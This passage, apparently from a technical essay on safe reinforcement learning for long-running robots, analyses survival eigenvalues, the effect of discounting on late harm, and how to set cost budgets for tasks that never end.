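After 1,000 steps this is 0.979, so a fresh episode has a failure probability of 2.1%. If the robot continues without a reset, each further stretch of 1,000 steps is more dangerous than the one before:

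| Stretch of 1,000 steps | Chance of failing in it, given no failure before |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2.1% |
| 2nd | 4.9% |
| 3rd | 6.6% |
| 5th | 8.3% |
| 10th | 9.4% |
| Long-run limit | 9.5% |

The increase stops because the mix of conditions stabilizes. Among robots that have survived a long time, 80% are in the safe condition and 20% in the risky one, so the hazard is 20% of 0.0005, or 0.0001 per step. Over 1,000 steps, that compounds to a 9.5% chance of failure.

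An evaluator who compounded the benchmark failure rate of 2.1% over ten minutes of work, or twelve episodes, would estimate a 22% risk of failure. The true risk is 62%. The union bound also fails if the evaluator uses the benchmark's $p$, since 12 times 2.1% is only 25%. The bound holds without independence, but it must be computed from the failure probabilities of the stretches the robot actually goes through, and only the first of those resembles a benchmark episode.

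### Long-run survival as an eigenvalue

The two factors in the formula for $S_t$, 0.9999 and 0.9995, are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only scales it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. After many steps, the term with the larger eigenvalue dominates, so the survival probability is multiplied by about 0.9999 at each step.

The other eigenvalue determines how quickly the influence of the robot's starting condition fades after a reset. This influence shrinks by a factor of 0.9995/0.9999 per step, so about 67% of it is left after 1,000 steps, and the benchmark episode ends long before the hazard has settled. If the influence faded within ten steps, a 1,000-step episode would measure the long-run rate quite well.

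In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) applied this analysis to simple walking models on rough ground. They call a machine "metastable" if it can walk for a very long time but is certain to fall eventually. They divided the machine's possible states into a fine mesh, calculated the probability of moving from each mesh point to every other, and treated a fall as a state the machine never leaves.

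One of their models is a rimless wheel with eight spokes that rolls down a slope whose steepness varies randomly around 8 degrees. Its survival factor is 0.999998446 per footfall, so on average it makes about 640,000 footfalls before it stops. The next eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed roughly halves with each footfall. For a machine like this, a constant hazard is a very good approximation after the first few footfalls.

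The same analysis applies to deep reinforcement learning policies. In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) trained two policies for a simulated two-legged robot, one on undisturbed flat ground and one with random pushes. They then tested both under the same set of strong pushes. The policy trained without pushes lasted 32 gait cycles on average, and the one trained with them lasted about 10,500.

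The second policy's lifetime depended heavily on which pushes could occur. With a 2% chance of a push in each gait cycle, and none in the first tenth of a second of the cycle, its mean time to failure was about 958,000 cycles, or five and a half days of non-stop walking at about half a second per cycle. Allowing the early pushes as well reduced this to 4,900 cycles, or 41 minutes. In the analysis, the robot never fell when 600-newton pushes were all forward or all backward, but when both could occur it fell after 32,260 cycles on average. The survival factor therefore depends on both the policy and its surroundings, and testing one disturbance at a time can miss failures that happen only when several disturbances are possible.

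### EigenSafe

A mesh becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions, as it does for a robot with cameras. Talele and Byl already needed 20,660 mesh points to cover twenty kinds of push. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) replaces the mesh with a neural network that learns the long-run survival factor and each state's relative safety from recorded experience.

They start from the same recursion as the two-stage example. The robot has a set of safe states, and once it leaves that set it has failed for good. Let $Z_\pi(t,x)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ keeps the robot safe for $t$ steps from state $x$. Then

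$$Z_\pi(t+1,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z_\pi(t,x')\right],$$

where $x'$ is the random next state and $Z_\pi$ is zero for any failed state. The right-hand side turns one function of the state into another. Jang and colleagues write this operation as $T_\pi$ and call it an operator. It does the job of the two-by-two matrix for a continuous range of states. It is also linear, so applying it to a sum of functions gives the sum of the separate results. Starting from a function that is 1 on every safe state and applying $T_\pi$ a total of $t$ times gives the survival probability after $t$ steps.

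Under certain assumptions, the operator has one dominant eigenvalue $\gamma_\pi$, between 0 and 1, with an eigenfunction $\phi_\pi$ that is positive on every safe state. (This $\gamma_\pi$ is unrelated to the discount factor, which has the same letter.) For large $t$,

$$Z_\pi(t,x) \approx c\,\phi_\pi(x)\,\gamma_\pi^t,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The eigenvalue is the long-run survival factor per step, and it is the same from every starting state. The eigenfunction compares the states. If it is twice as large in one state as in another, a robot starting there is twice as likely to be still working at any late time.

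Jang and colleagues illustrate this with a small gridworld in which each square has an arrow. The agent follows the arrow with probability 0.6, moves to each of the other three neighbouring squares with probability 0.1, and stays where it is with probability 0.1. It fails if it enters a grey square or leaves the map. The survival probabilities from three different starting squares differ at first, but on a logarithmic scale all three curves eventually fall with the same slope, which the eigenvalue determines. The eigenfunction is larger on the safer squares.

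The two-stage example works the same way if the risky robot has a 0.0001 chance per step of returning to the safe condition. The dominant eigenvalue is then 0.99992, so the long-run risk is 7.8% per 1,000 steps. The eigenfunction is 1 in the safe condition and 0.19 in the risky one.

Jang and colleagues choose between actions using a second eigenfunction, $\psi_\pi(x,u)$, which scores a state $x$ together with an action $u$ and has the same eigenvalue. They represent $\psi_\pi$ by a neural network and the eigenvalue $\gamma$ by an adjustable number. For each recorded transition from $x$ to $x'$, training reduces the squared difference between $\psi(x',u')$ and $\gamma\psi(x,u)$, where $u'$ is the policy's next action and $\psi(x',u')$ is set to zero if the robot has failed. A second term keeps the largest value of $\psi$ near 1, because otherwise a network that always outputs zero would reduce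 the squared difference to zero.

Every eigenfunction satisfies this equation, so Jang and colleagues rely on the principle of power iteration to find the dominant one. In power iteration, a computer repeatedly applies an operator to a starting guess, rescaling each time, until only the dominant part is left. They can also add a penalty for negative values, because under their assumptions every real eigenfunction except the dominant one is negative somewhere.

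### Results and limits of the learned eigenvalue

Jang and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, requiring the eigenvalue to be at least 1. A running robot must keep its body low, a hopping robot must keep its body high, a lunar lander must stay within limits on speed, tilt and position, and a four-legged robot must carry a ball without dropping it. They compared EigenSafe with two other safe methods and an unconstrained one, measuring total reward and the number of steps before a failure. EigenSafe had the best balance between these two measures on all four tasks, and its eigenvalue estimates rose towards 1 during training.

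The test episodes were much shorter than the long horizons the method is meant for, lasting at most 200 steps for the running robot and 400 for the others. Each result comes from 60 episodes, or at most 24,000 steps, which is 20 minutes of the example robot's work. A policy with a survival factor of 0.9999 would get through 400 steps about 96% of the time, but would fail after about 10,000 steps on average.

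The estimate would also have to be very precise. For a yearly risk of 1%, the example robot's survival factor has to be within about $4.8\times10^{-11}$ of 1. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning can't represent anything between 1 and roughly $1-6\times10^{-8}$, and a robot with the lower of those two survival factors would almost certainly fail within a year. Software could store the distance from 1 instead, but the data would still have to contain enough failures to estimate it. The learned eigenvalue seems more useful for guiding training away from danger than for estimating a yearly risk.

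The physical experiment used only the scores for actions. A UR3 robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. Jang and colleagues collected 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones and trained a policy to imitate them. At each step, the policy proposed 50 actions and the robot carried out the one with the tenth-highest safety score. In 20 trials per setting, this worked better than imitation alone or a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. Always taking the top-scoring action worked less well, because that action was more likely to be unlike anything in the data, where the score is unreliable. In one run where the robot did not use the scores to choose actions, the score dropped when the gripper took a poor hold of the bowl, before any almonds spilled.

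The eigenvalue from this experiment describes the behaviour in the demonstrations, more than half of which were failures, so it isn't the filtered robot's survival factor. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs failures to learn from and may be unable to distinguish safe states from unfamiliar ones. The method can also overestimate safety early in training, while the policy is still changing.

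A high long-run survival factor isn't always the right goal either. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) compare choices by their results over all sufficiently long horizons. In one of their examples, the first action leads to a 0.11 chance per period of reaching a certain state. The second leads to a chance of 0.5 in the first period and 0.1 in every later one. If that state is a failure, the second action has the better long-run survival factor, so choosing by eigenvalue would select it. But its survival probability overtakes the first action's only at the 53rd move, when both are down to about 0.2%, so hardly any robot would last long enough to benefit. The mean time to failure is about 9 periods for the first action and 6 for the second.

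Jang and colleagues' mathematical results rest on four assumptions, besides a policy and surroundings that don't change over time:

- The safe set is bounded and includes its boundary.
- The probabilities of the next state vary smoothly with the current state.
- From any safe state, the robot has some chance of reaching every other part of the safe set before it fails.
- A single number of steps is enough to make all of those journeys possible. This rules out strict cycles, such as a system that alternates between two states and survives each move with probability 0.5. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, so neither dominates.

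They consider all four assumptions mild for real robots, arguing that joint limits keep the states bounded and that noise lets a robot reach all of the connected safe region. The third is harder to accept for a machine that has to last for years, because batteries age and wheels wear down, and noise doesn't restore them. The original two-stage example breaks this assumption because the robot can't return to the safe condition. Its eigenfunction is zero in the risky condition, where survival probability shrinks by a factor of 0.9995 per step rather than the dominant 0.9999.

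The mixed population also violates the assumption, because good robots never become bad ones. The population's dominant eigenvalue is exactly 1, which is the survival factor of the half that never fails, even though the other half will almost certainly fail within about a week.

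## Checking what discounting does to late harm

A robot whose hazard rises after a reset does most of its harm late in a run. Most safe reinforcement learning algorithms give such harm very little weight, because they train on a discounted cost, which multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

$$C_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right].$$

At the common setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe step at step 1,000 counts 0.00004 times as much as one at the start. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it counts 0.37 times as much. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 steps (5 seconds of the example robot's work) at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps (50 seconds) at $\gamma = 0.999$.

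### Why algorithms discount

One reason to discount is that a task without an end can have an infinite total cost. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) note in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting keeps this total finite, but they argue against using it for continuing tasks.

Discounting also makes learning more stable. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward or cost from each state. Training repeatedly replaces the critic's estimate for a state with the immediate reward or cost plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next state. In the simplest case, which uses a table of values instead of a network, each full round of replacements multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge when $\gamma < 1$. If $\gamma = 1$ and the task never ends, the error is not guaranteed to shrink.

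In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained PPO on simulated robots with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. They scored it on undiscounted reward, so in theory the critic should have used $\gamma = 1$. Of the five values of $\gamma$ they tried, from 0.95 to 1, the best was always below 1, and using 1 usually reduced performance.

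Part of the explanation is noise, since a sum over a whole episode varies more than a sum over its next hundred steps. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a critic with a longer horizon also has a harder function to learn and generalises less well. They inferred this from a test in which they gave the critic extra sampled transitions to reduce the noise in its training targets. Performance at $\gamma = 1$ dropped substantially in four of six tasks, whereas at 0.99 the extra data did little harm. A designer who wants late harm to count therefore can't just set the discount factor to 1 and expect training to work as before.

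### Two policies with harm at different times

The example robot could follow either of two policies. Under Policy A, it clips the edge of a marked-off area every 400 steps (20 seconds), at a cost of 1 each time. Under Policy B, it has no unsafe steps for the first minute, but at step 1,200 it stops in front of a fire exit and stays there, at a cost of 1 per step from then on.

With A's first cost at step 400, the discounted costs are

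$$C_\gamma(A) = \gamma^{400}+\gamma^{800}+\dots = \frac{\gamma^{400}}{1-\gamma^{400}}, \qquad C_\gamma(B) = \gamma^{1200}+\gamma^{1201}+\dots = \frac{\gamma^{1200}}{1-\gamma}.$$

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.018 | 0.0006 |
| Total cost in a 1,000-step episode | 2 | 0 |
| Discounted cost, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 2.0 | 301 |
| Long-run average cost per step | 0.0025 | 1 |
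| Unsafe steps in an 8-hour day | 1,440 | about 574,800 |

Over a working day, policy B has about 400 times as many unsafe steps as policy A, yet both the usual benchmark total and the discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99, rank B as safer. The the benchmark total is misleading because the episode stops before step 1,200. The discounted cost includes every later step but gives it almost no weight.

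Raising the discount factor above about 0.994 reverses the ranking here because B's harm begins fairly soon. If B reached the fire exit after about 6,200 steps, or just over five minutes, it would again look safer than A at $\gamma = 0.999$. For any fixed discount factor below 1, a long enough delay makes permanent harm look better than A's occasional clipping.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted sum of step costs of 0 or 1 can't exceed 100, even if the harm is permanent. Suppose the robot could free the fire exit with a single manoeuvre that cost 150. A planner minimising discounted cost would leave the robot where it was, even though the undiscounted cost of blocking the exit would reach 150 within 150 steps. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, analyse the conditions under which discounting makes a planner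 fail to achieve its goal. They object that the discount factor "has little meaning in an engineering context", where costs usually stand for resources such as time or energy, and recommend optimising the true cost.

Naik and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that under discounting, the better policy depends on the state in which the comparison starts. B has the lower discounted cost from the reset, but a robot already parked at the exit has a higher discounted cost than A. This wouldn't matter if a policy could choose the best action separately in every state, because one policy would then be best everywhere. A neural network of limited size usually can't do that, so improving its behaviour in some states can worsen it in others, and the designer has to decide which states count most. Measuring from the reset gives priority to states that a deployed robot may visit only once.

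### The weight that most algorithms leave out

The calculation above describes the objective that papers usually state, but the training updates often follow a different rule, which gives late harm more influence.

PPO and related methods are actor-critic algorithms: the actor is the policy, and the critic's estimates determine how to change it. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, the direction that increases the discounted reward fastest is

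$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t,a_t)\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\psi(s_t,a_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$, and $Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)$ is the discounted sum of everything that follows the action. In a Lagrangian method, $Q_\gamma$ would combine the reward with a penalty on cost. Discounting enters this formula twice. Inside $Q_\gamma$, it reduces the weight of consequences long after an action. The outer factor $\gamma^t$ reduces the weight of the action itself if the robot takes it late in the run.

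Most software leaves out the outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO and TRPO, and found that all eight omit it. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions the omission. Mestres and colleagues later listed it among the sources of bias in training their humanoid and drone policies.

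Omitting the outer factor helps policy B. Suppose training episodes last 2,000 steps, as they do on some CRAX tasks, so the robot spends the last 800 blocking the exit. With the outer factor, each of those 800 steps would have a weight of at most 0.000006 in the update. Without it, each counts as much as the first step, and the robot can learn to drive away from the exit.

Nota and Thomas worked out what the shortened update computes. It equals

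$$\sum_s d_\gamma(s)\,\frac{\partial V_\gamma(s)}{\partial\theta}, \qquad d_\gamma(s) = P(s_0=s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}P(s_t=s),$$

where $V_\gamma(s)$ is the discounted value of starting from state $s$. The starting state has a weight of 1 and every later state has a weight of $1-\gamma$, no matter how late it comes. These weights are right because an action at step $i$ affects the value of every state the robot passed through on the way there, with a discount for the distance. Adding up those effects gives

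$$\gamma^i + \sum_{t=1}^{i}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{i-t} = \gamma^i + (1-\gamma^i) = 1,$$

so each action has a total weight of 1, as it should when the outer factor is missing. In a 1,000-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, the later states have a combined weight of 9.99, about ten times that of the starting state.

The drawback is that the update may not improve any single objective. It accounts for the effect of a policy change on the value of each state, but not on which states the robot reaches. Nota and Thomas prove that, for every discount factor below 1, there are tasks where the update isn't the gradient of any function.

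Nota and Thomas also give a small example in which the shortened update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has to use the same policy in every state. Always taking the good action earns rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always taking the bad one earns −1, 2 and −100. With a discount factor of 0, the critic estimates only immediate rewards. The shortened update adds a small push towards the good action from the first state to a larger push towards the bad action from the second, so the policy moves towards the bad action. Always taking that action gives the worst undiscounted total and also the worst discounted total, which counts only the first reward. They say similar examples exist for discount factors of 0.99 and above if the task is long enough.

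How often this happens in real training is unclear. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the outer factor have worked well in practice and consider the reason an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) offers some reassurance by treating the shortened update as a biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient and bounding the bias in proportion to $1-\gamma$. However, Zhang and colleagues built test environments where the reward changes sign after a certain step. When they scored policies on discounted reward there, keeping the outer factor worked better because early and late experience required different behaviour.

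### Averaging over the states a policy visits

In a very long run, the starting state stops having an influence, and a state's weight in the update becomes proportional to how often the robot visits it. The discounted cost is then simply related to the long-run average.

Suppose the policy has a stationary distribution $d_\pi$, which gives the fraction of time the robot spends in each state. If the robot's state follows this distribution now, it also will at the next step. Let $V_\gamma(s)$ now stand for the discounted cost from state $s$, and $c(s)$ for the expected cost of one step there. Then

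$$V_\gamma(s) = c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_\gamma(s')\mid s\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Average both sides over $d_\pi$. The left side becomes the average discounted cost, $\bar V_\gamma$, and the first term on the right becomes the long-run average cost per step, $\bar c$. Since the next state has the same distribution as the present one, the last term becomes $\gamma\bar V_\gamma$. So

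$$\bar V_\gamma = \bar c + \gamma\bar V_\gamma, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \bar V_\gamma = \frac{\bar c}{1-\gamma}.$$

Naik and colleagues give the same result for rewards. It holds for any discount factor below 1, so an evaluator can rank policies A and B correctly even with a critic that has a five-second horizon, by averaging the critic's values over the states each policy visits in the long run. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the average discounted cost is $0.0025/0.01 = 0.25$ for policy A and $1/0.01 = 100$ for policy B. Measured from the reset, the same discount factor gave 0.018 for A and 0.0006 for B, so most of the error came from measuring only at the start.

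### Harm that stays hidden

Naik and colleagues warn that the discount factor can matter even when training visits the late states. The formula compares whole policies, each over its own distribution of states, but an algorithm usually improves a policy one action at a time, based on discounted consequences. In their example, one action earns a reward of 1 immediately and the other earns 2 after five steps. With a small discount factor, an algorithm that picks the action with the higher discounted value takes the immediate reward, even though the other action has the higher long-run average reward.

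The equivalent problem for safety is an early decision with late, irreversible consequences. Suppose a ramp saves the robot time but always leaves it stuck in front of the fire exit 2,000 steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfectly accurate critic would add only about 0.0000002 to the cost of taking the ramp, so almost any time saved would outweigh it. Even if training included thousands of steps in front of the exit, all at full weight, those steps would not discourage the robot from taking the ramp, because by then no action can undo that choice.

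Policy B is different because the robot can drive away from the exit at any time, so the action that ends the harm comes just before the benefit. Leaving out the outer factor helps with this kind of harm, but it doesn't lengthen the critic's horizon or help with harm that training never reaches. Time limits need a separate check because, if every training episode ends at step 1,000, policy B's unsafe steps never enter the data, no matter how steps are weighted.

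In theory, a high enough discount factor would solve the problem of the ramp. At 0.999, the same critic would estimate the ramp's cost at 135. A task with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor above which the policy with the best discounted value from every state also has the best long-run average. But Naik and colleagues point out that this critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and that most algorithms become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1. They recommend optimising the average directly, which removes the discount factor from the objective.

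### Converting a cost limit

Discounting changes the size of a cost as well as its timing, so a limit on an episode's total can't serve unchanged as a limit on a discounted sum. If the robot incurs cost at a steady rate of $d/T$ per step, where $d$ is the limit for an episode of $T$ steps, its discounted cost over an endless run is

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

The usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode is a rate of 0.025 per step, which corresponds to a discounted limit of 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer who kept 25 as the discounted limit would permit a rate of 0.25 per step, or 250 unsafe steps per episode, ten times the intended rate.

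| Discount factor | Effective horizon for the example robot | Discounted limit equivalent to 25 per 1,000 steps | Steady rate that a discounted limit of 25 permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 s | 0.5 | any rate |
| 0.99 | 5 s | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 50 s | 25 | 0.025 |
| 0.9999 | 8 min 20 s | 250 | 0.0025 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that is unsafe on every step has a discounted cost of only 20, so a limit of 25 rules out nothing. That limit is correct only with a discount factor of 0.999, where the effective horizon equals the episode length.

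Even the correct conversion holds only if cost arrives at a steady rate. If a robot has 25 unsafe steps in an episode and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted cost is about 2.5 when those steps are spread evenly, 22.2 when they come at the start, and 0.001 when they come at the end. All three episodes have the same benchmark score, but under a discounted limit of 2.5, the episode with early violations would fail and the one with late violations would easily pass.

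Papers don't always distinguish discounted from undiscounted cost. Like Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX defines its constraint on discounted cost but scores policies on undiscounted episode totals. Tomilin and colleagues treat these totals as estimates of the discounted cost. Their Lagrangian methods avoid the tenfold error because they adjust the penalty by comparing cost with the per-step limit, $d/T$. On the Goal task, the standard Lagrangian method had final costs of 25.0, 23.8 and 24.9 with discount factors of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995, respectively.

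That stability doesn't show that a short horizon is safe in general. The Point robot in that task acts 125 times a second, so a discount factor of 0.95 gives it an effective horizon of 0.16 seconds. This seems enough to control its cost because the hazards are circles and obstacles that it can steer around at the last moment. A task with an equivalent of the ramp would test the discount factor much better.

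PPOSauté, another method in CRAX, is far more sensitive to discounting. It adds the remaining safety budget to the robot's observations and applies a separate discount factor to that budget. On the Goal task, its final cost was 99.8 with a budget discount of 0.95 and 93.6 with 0.99, both far above the limit of 25. With 0.999, its cost fell to 0.2, but its reward fell from 34.6 to −0.6. Each figure is an average over only three seeds, but the differences in cost are very large.

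The effect of a discounted limit depends on which states it applies from, as well as on its size. CRAX's formal definition requires the limit to hold from every state, not just from the reset. A policy that met this condition would have an average discounted cost of at most $d$ and so, by the formula in the previous part, a long-run average cost of at most $(1-\gamma)d$ per step. For a limit of 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is the intended 0.025. Policy B would break the limit from step 833, because a robot 367 steps away from permanent harm already has a discounted cost of 2.5.

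In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) limit discounted cost separately for each starting state from which some policy can meet the limit. The cost has its own discount factor. They object that the usual average over starting states allows some to be unsafe if others compensate. Their method would catch policy B if the starting states included some from late in a run and the critic had learned what happens after step 1,200.

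### Discounting as a random lifetime

Discounted cost can reasonably be defended as a safety measure because it describes a robot with a random lifetime. Suppose that after every step the robot continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops for good. It reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so its expected total cost before stopping equals the discounted cost. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues interpret the discount factor this way in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

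*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* uses the same idea to turn a discounted cost into a probability. Its constraint is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,P(\text{safe for } h \text{ steps}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$ is the probability of a lifetime of $h$ steps, so the left side is the probability that the robot stays safe throughout a random lifetime. Since the unsafe event can happen at most once in this formulation, a limit of $\delta$ on the discounted cost also limits the probability of failure. Few benchmark costs have such a clear meaning.

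The difficulty is that this lifetime is short. Its mean is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. For the example robot, that is five seconds, and half of the weight falls on lifetimes under 3.5 seconds. A policy that always fails at step 1,200 would have a discounted failure probability of about 0.000006, because so few lifetimes last that long.

The measure can also make a steady risk look small. A robot with a failure probability of 0.001 per 1,000-step episode has a hazard rate of about $10^{-6}$ per step. Its chance of failing within a random lifetime with a mean of 100 steps is about 0.0001. As calculated earlier, the same robot has a 44% chance of failing during its first working day. If the hazard rate is constant, an evaluator can recover it by multiplying the discounted failure probability by $1-\gamma$, then compound it over the real lifetime. If the hazard rises after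 the first few seconds, the recovered rate will be too low.

The other option is to choose the discount factor to match the deployment. A mean lifetime of one working day requires $\gamma \approx 0.9999983$, and a mean of one year requires $1-\gamma \approx 4.8\times10^{-9}$. For a year, a 32-bit floating-point number would again round $\gamma$ to 1. Zhang and colleagues found learning harder at $\gamma = 1$ with episodes of only 1,000 steps, so training a critic over these much longer horizons would probably be very difficult.

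Discounting makes safety estimates conservative in one kind of problem. Hsu and colleagues study robots that have to reach a target without entering a forbidden region on the way. In their discounted version, a run may stop at any step, and stopping before the target doesn't count as success, so a state qualifies as safe only if the robot can succeed fairly soon. They prove that success is possible from every state identified this way, and that under mild conditions the set of these states converges to the full set from which success is possible as the discount factor approaches 1. But they note that an earlier discounted method for safety alone, without a target, lacks this guarantee. That method is closer to the problem of staying safe in a task that never ends.

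### When a discounted cost limits the chance of failure

A discounted cost can also bound the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps. Let each unsafe step cost 1. During the first $H$ steps after the reset, every unsafe step has a discount weight of at least $\gamma^H$, so

$$P(\text{any violation in the first } H \text{ steps}) \le \frac{C_\gamma}{\gamma^H}.$$

Guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 1% over 1,000 steps would require a discounted cost below 0.0000004 at $\gamma = 0.99$, or below 0.0037 at 0.999. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar relationship. It sets the discount factor large enough that meeting a discounted limit keeps the whole run within bounds with high probability, but only over a finite horizon.

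Mestres and colleagues calculated how much discounting weakens their own constraint, which otherwise limits the chance of a violation in an episode of $H$ steps to $\delta$. Its cost function gives the robot an allowance of $\delta/H$ per step to set against unsafe steps. With discounting, the robot earns almost full credit for safe steps at the start, while an unsafe step near the end costs it very little. The guaranteed limit therefore rises from $\delta$ to $\delta\kappa$, where

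$$\kappa = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

For an episode of 1,000 steps, the length of their drone episodes, and a target of $\delta = 1\%$, the formula gives these limits:

| Discount factor | $\kappa$ | Guaranteed limit on the chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,293 | none |
| 0.999 | 1.72 | 1.72% |
| 0.9999 | 1.05 | 1.05% |

These are worst cases, in which every violation comes at the very end of the episode. Mestres and colleagues say that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that a discount factor below 1 worked better in their experiments. They also show that dividing the allowance of $\delta/H$ per step by $\kappa$ restores the original guarantee. This makes the constraint 1.72 times stricter at $\gamma = 0.999$, which may be acceptable, but 2,293 times stricter at $\gamma = 0.99$, where a policy that could meet it might do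 very little work.

The correction grows quickly with run length because $\kappa$ depends mainly on the number of effective horizons in the run. $\kappa$ is about 1.7 for one effective horizon and more than 2,000 for ten. Even at $\gamma = 0.999$, an 8-hour day contains 576 effective horizons, which puts $\kappa$ above $10^{240}$.

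## Choosing a constraint for a task that does not end

In the benchmarks, the limit of 25 unsafe steps applies to one 1,000-step episode, and the count returns to zero at the next reset. A deployed robot has no resets, so its designer has to choose how long a period the limit covers. A discounted limit doesn't settle this, because its effective horizon at the usual discount factors is under a minute of work. Counting unsafe steps is also the wrong approach for some kinds of harm.

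### Ways to apply 25 per 1,000 steps

Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit applies to what the example robot actually does, not to an average over many runs. The designer could reset the budget to 25 every 1,000 steps, as the benchmark does. A rolling window would allow at most 25 unsafe steps in any 1,000 consecutive steps. A rate limit would cap the long-run average cost at 0.025 per step. A lifetime budget would set one total for the whole deployment, and a per-step limit would cap the cost of each step.

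| Constraint | Longest unbroken violation it permits | Most unsafe steps it permits in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh budget of 25 every 1,000 steps | 50 steps (2.5 s) | 5.26 million |
| At most 25 in any 1,000 consecutive steps | 25 steps (1.25 s) | 5.26 million |
| Long-run average of 0.025 | any finite length | no limit |
| One budget of 5.26 million for the year | 5.26 million steps (9 working days) | 5.26 million |
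| One budget of 25 for life | 25 steps (1.25 s) | 25 |
| At most 0.025 on each step | 0 | 0 |

The fresh budget allows 50 unsafe steps in a row because the robot can use up one budget on steps 976 to 1,000 and the next on steps 1,001 to 1,025. This never happens in a simulator because the reset moves the robot after step 1,000. If the limit applies only to expected cost, as in the benchmarks, the run of unsafe steps can be even longer than 50.

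A rolling window closes this gap, but the robot has to store the times of its last 25 unsafe steps. A single counter uses less memory. It starts at 25, drops by 1 with every unsafe step, and refills by 0.025 per step up to a cap of 25. This also limits unbroken violations to 25 steps, although the robot could still fit nearly 50 unsafe steps into some windows of 1,000.

A lifetime budget of 25 would run out after 50 seconds at the benchmark's rate. A budget scaled up for a year's work would last the year at that rate, but the robot could use all of it in the first nine days.

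If each step costs either 0 or 1, a per-step limit of 0.025 rules out every unsafe step, so it amounts to a zero-cost constraint. Per-step limits are more useful for graded costs such as contact force, because they cap the severity of each event. A limit on the total cost can't do this unless that limit is very small.

### Tracking the remaining budget

A policy has to know the running total to respect a limit on it. Suppose a robot may have at most one contact over two deliveries, and each delivery offers a shortcut with a 50% chance of a contact. A policy that knows whether the first shortcut caused a contact can take the second one if it didn't. This policy takes 1.5 shortcuts on average and never exceeds the limit. A policy without that information can safely take only one.

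Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the robot's observations. It starts at the limit $d$ and changes at each step according to

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_s},$$

where $\gamma_s$ is a discount factor for the cost. The robot receives its normal reward while $z_t \ge 0$ and a fixed penalty on every step once $z_t$ is negative. With an infinite penalty, a policy that achieves a finite result must stay within budget with probability 1, whereas the benchmark constraint limits only the average. Because the method changes the environment and not the learning algorithm, it works with PPO, TRPO and many others.

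In practice the penalty has to be finite. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of three algorithms stayed within budget in all test runs, while constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian methods sometimes exceeded it. On Safety Gym tasks, a few Sauté runs also went over budget. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 on a double pendulum reduced the number of overruns, but penalties of 10,000 or more caused additional overruns, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

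They develop the theory for endless runs but train and test in episodes, with $\gamma_s = 1$. The remaining budget $z_t$ then never increases, so in a continuing task it has to last the robot's lifetime, and the designer has to know that lifetime to choose the initial budget. Once the budget is spent, the penalty is the same whatever the robot does, so the reward no longer discourages further unsafe steps. In an episode, a reset soon restores the budget, but a deployed robot would need a separate rule, such as shutting down.

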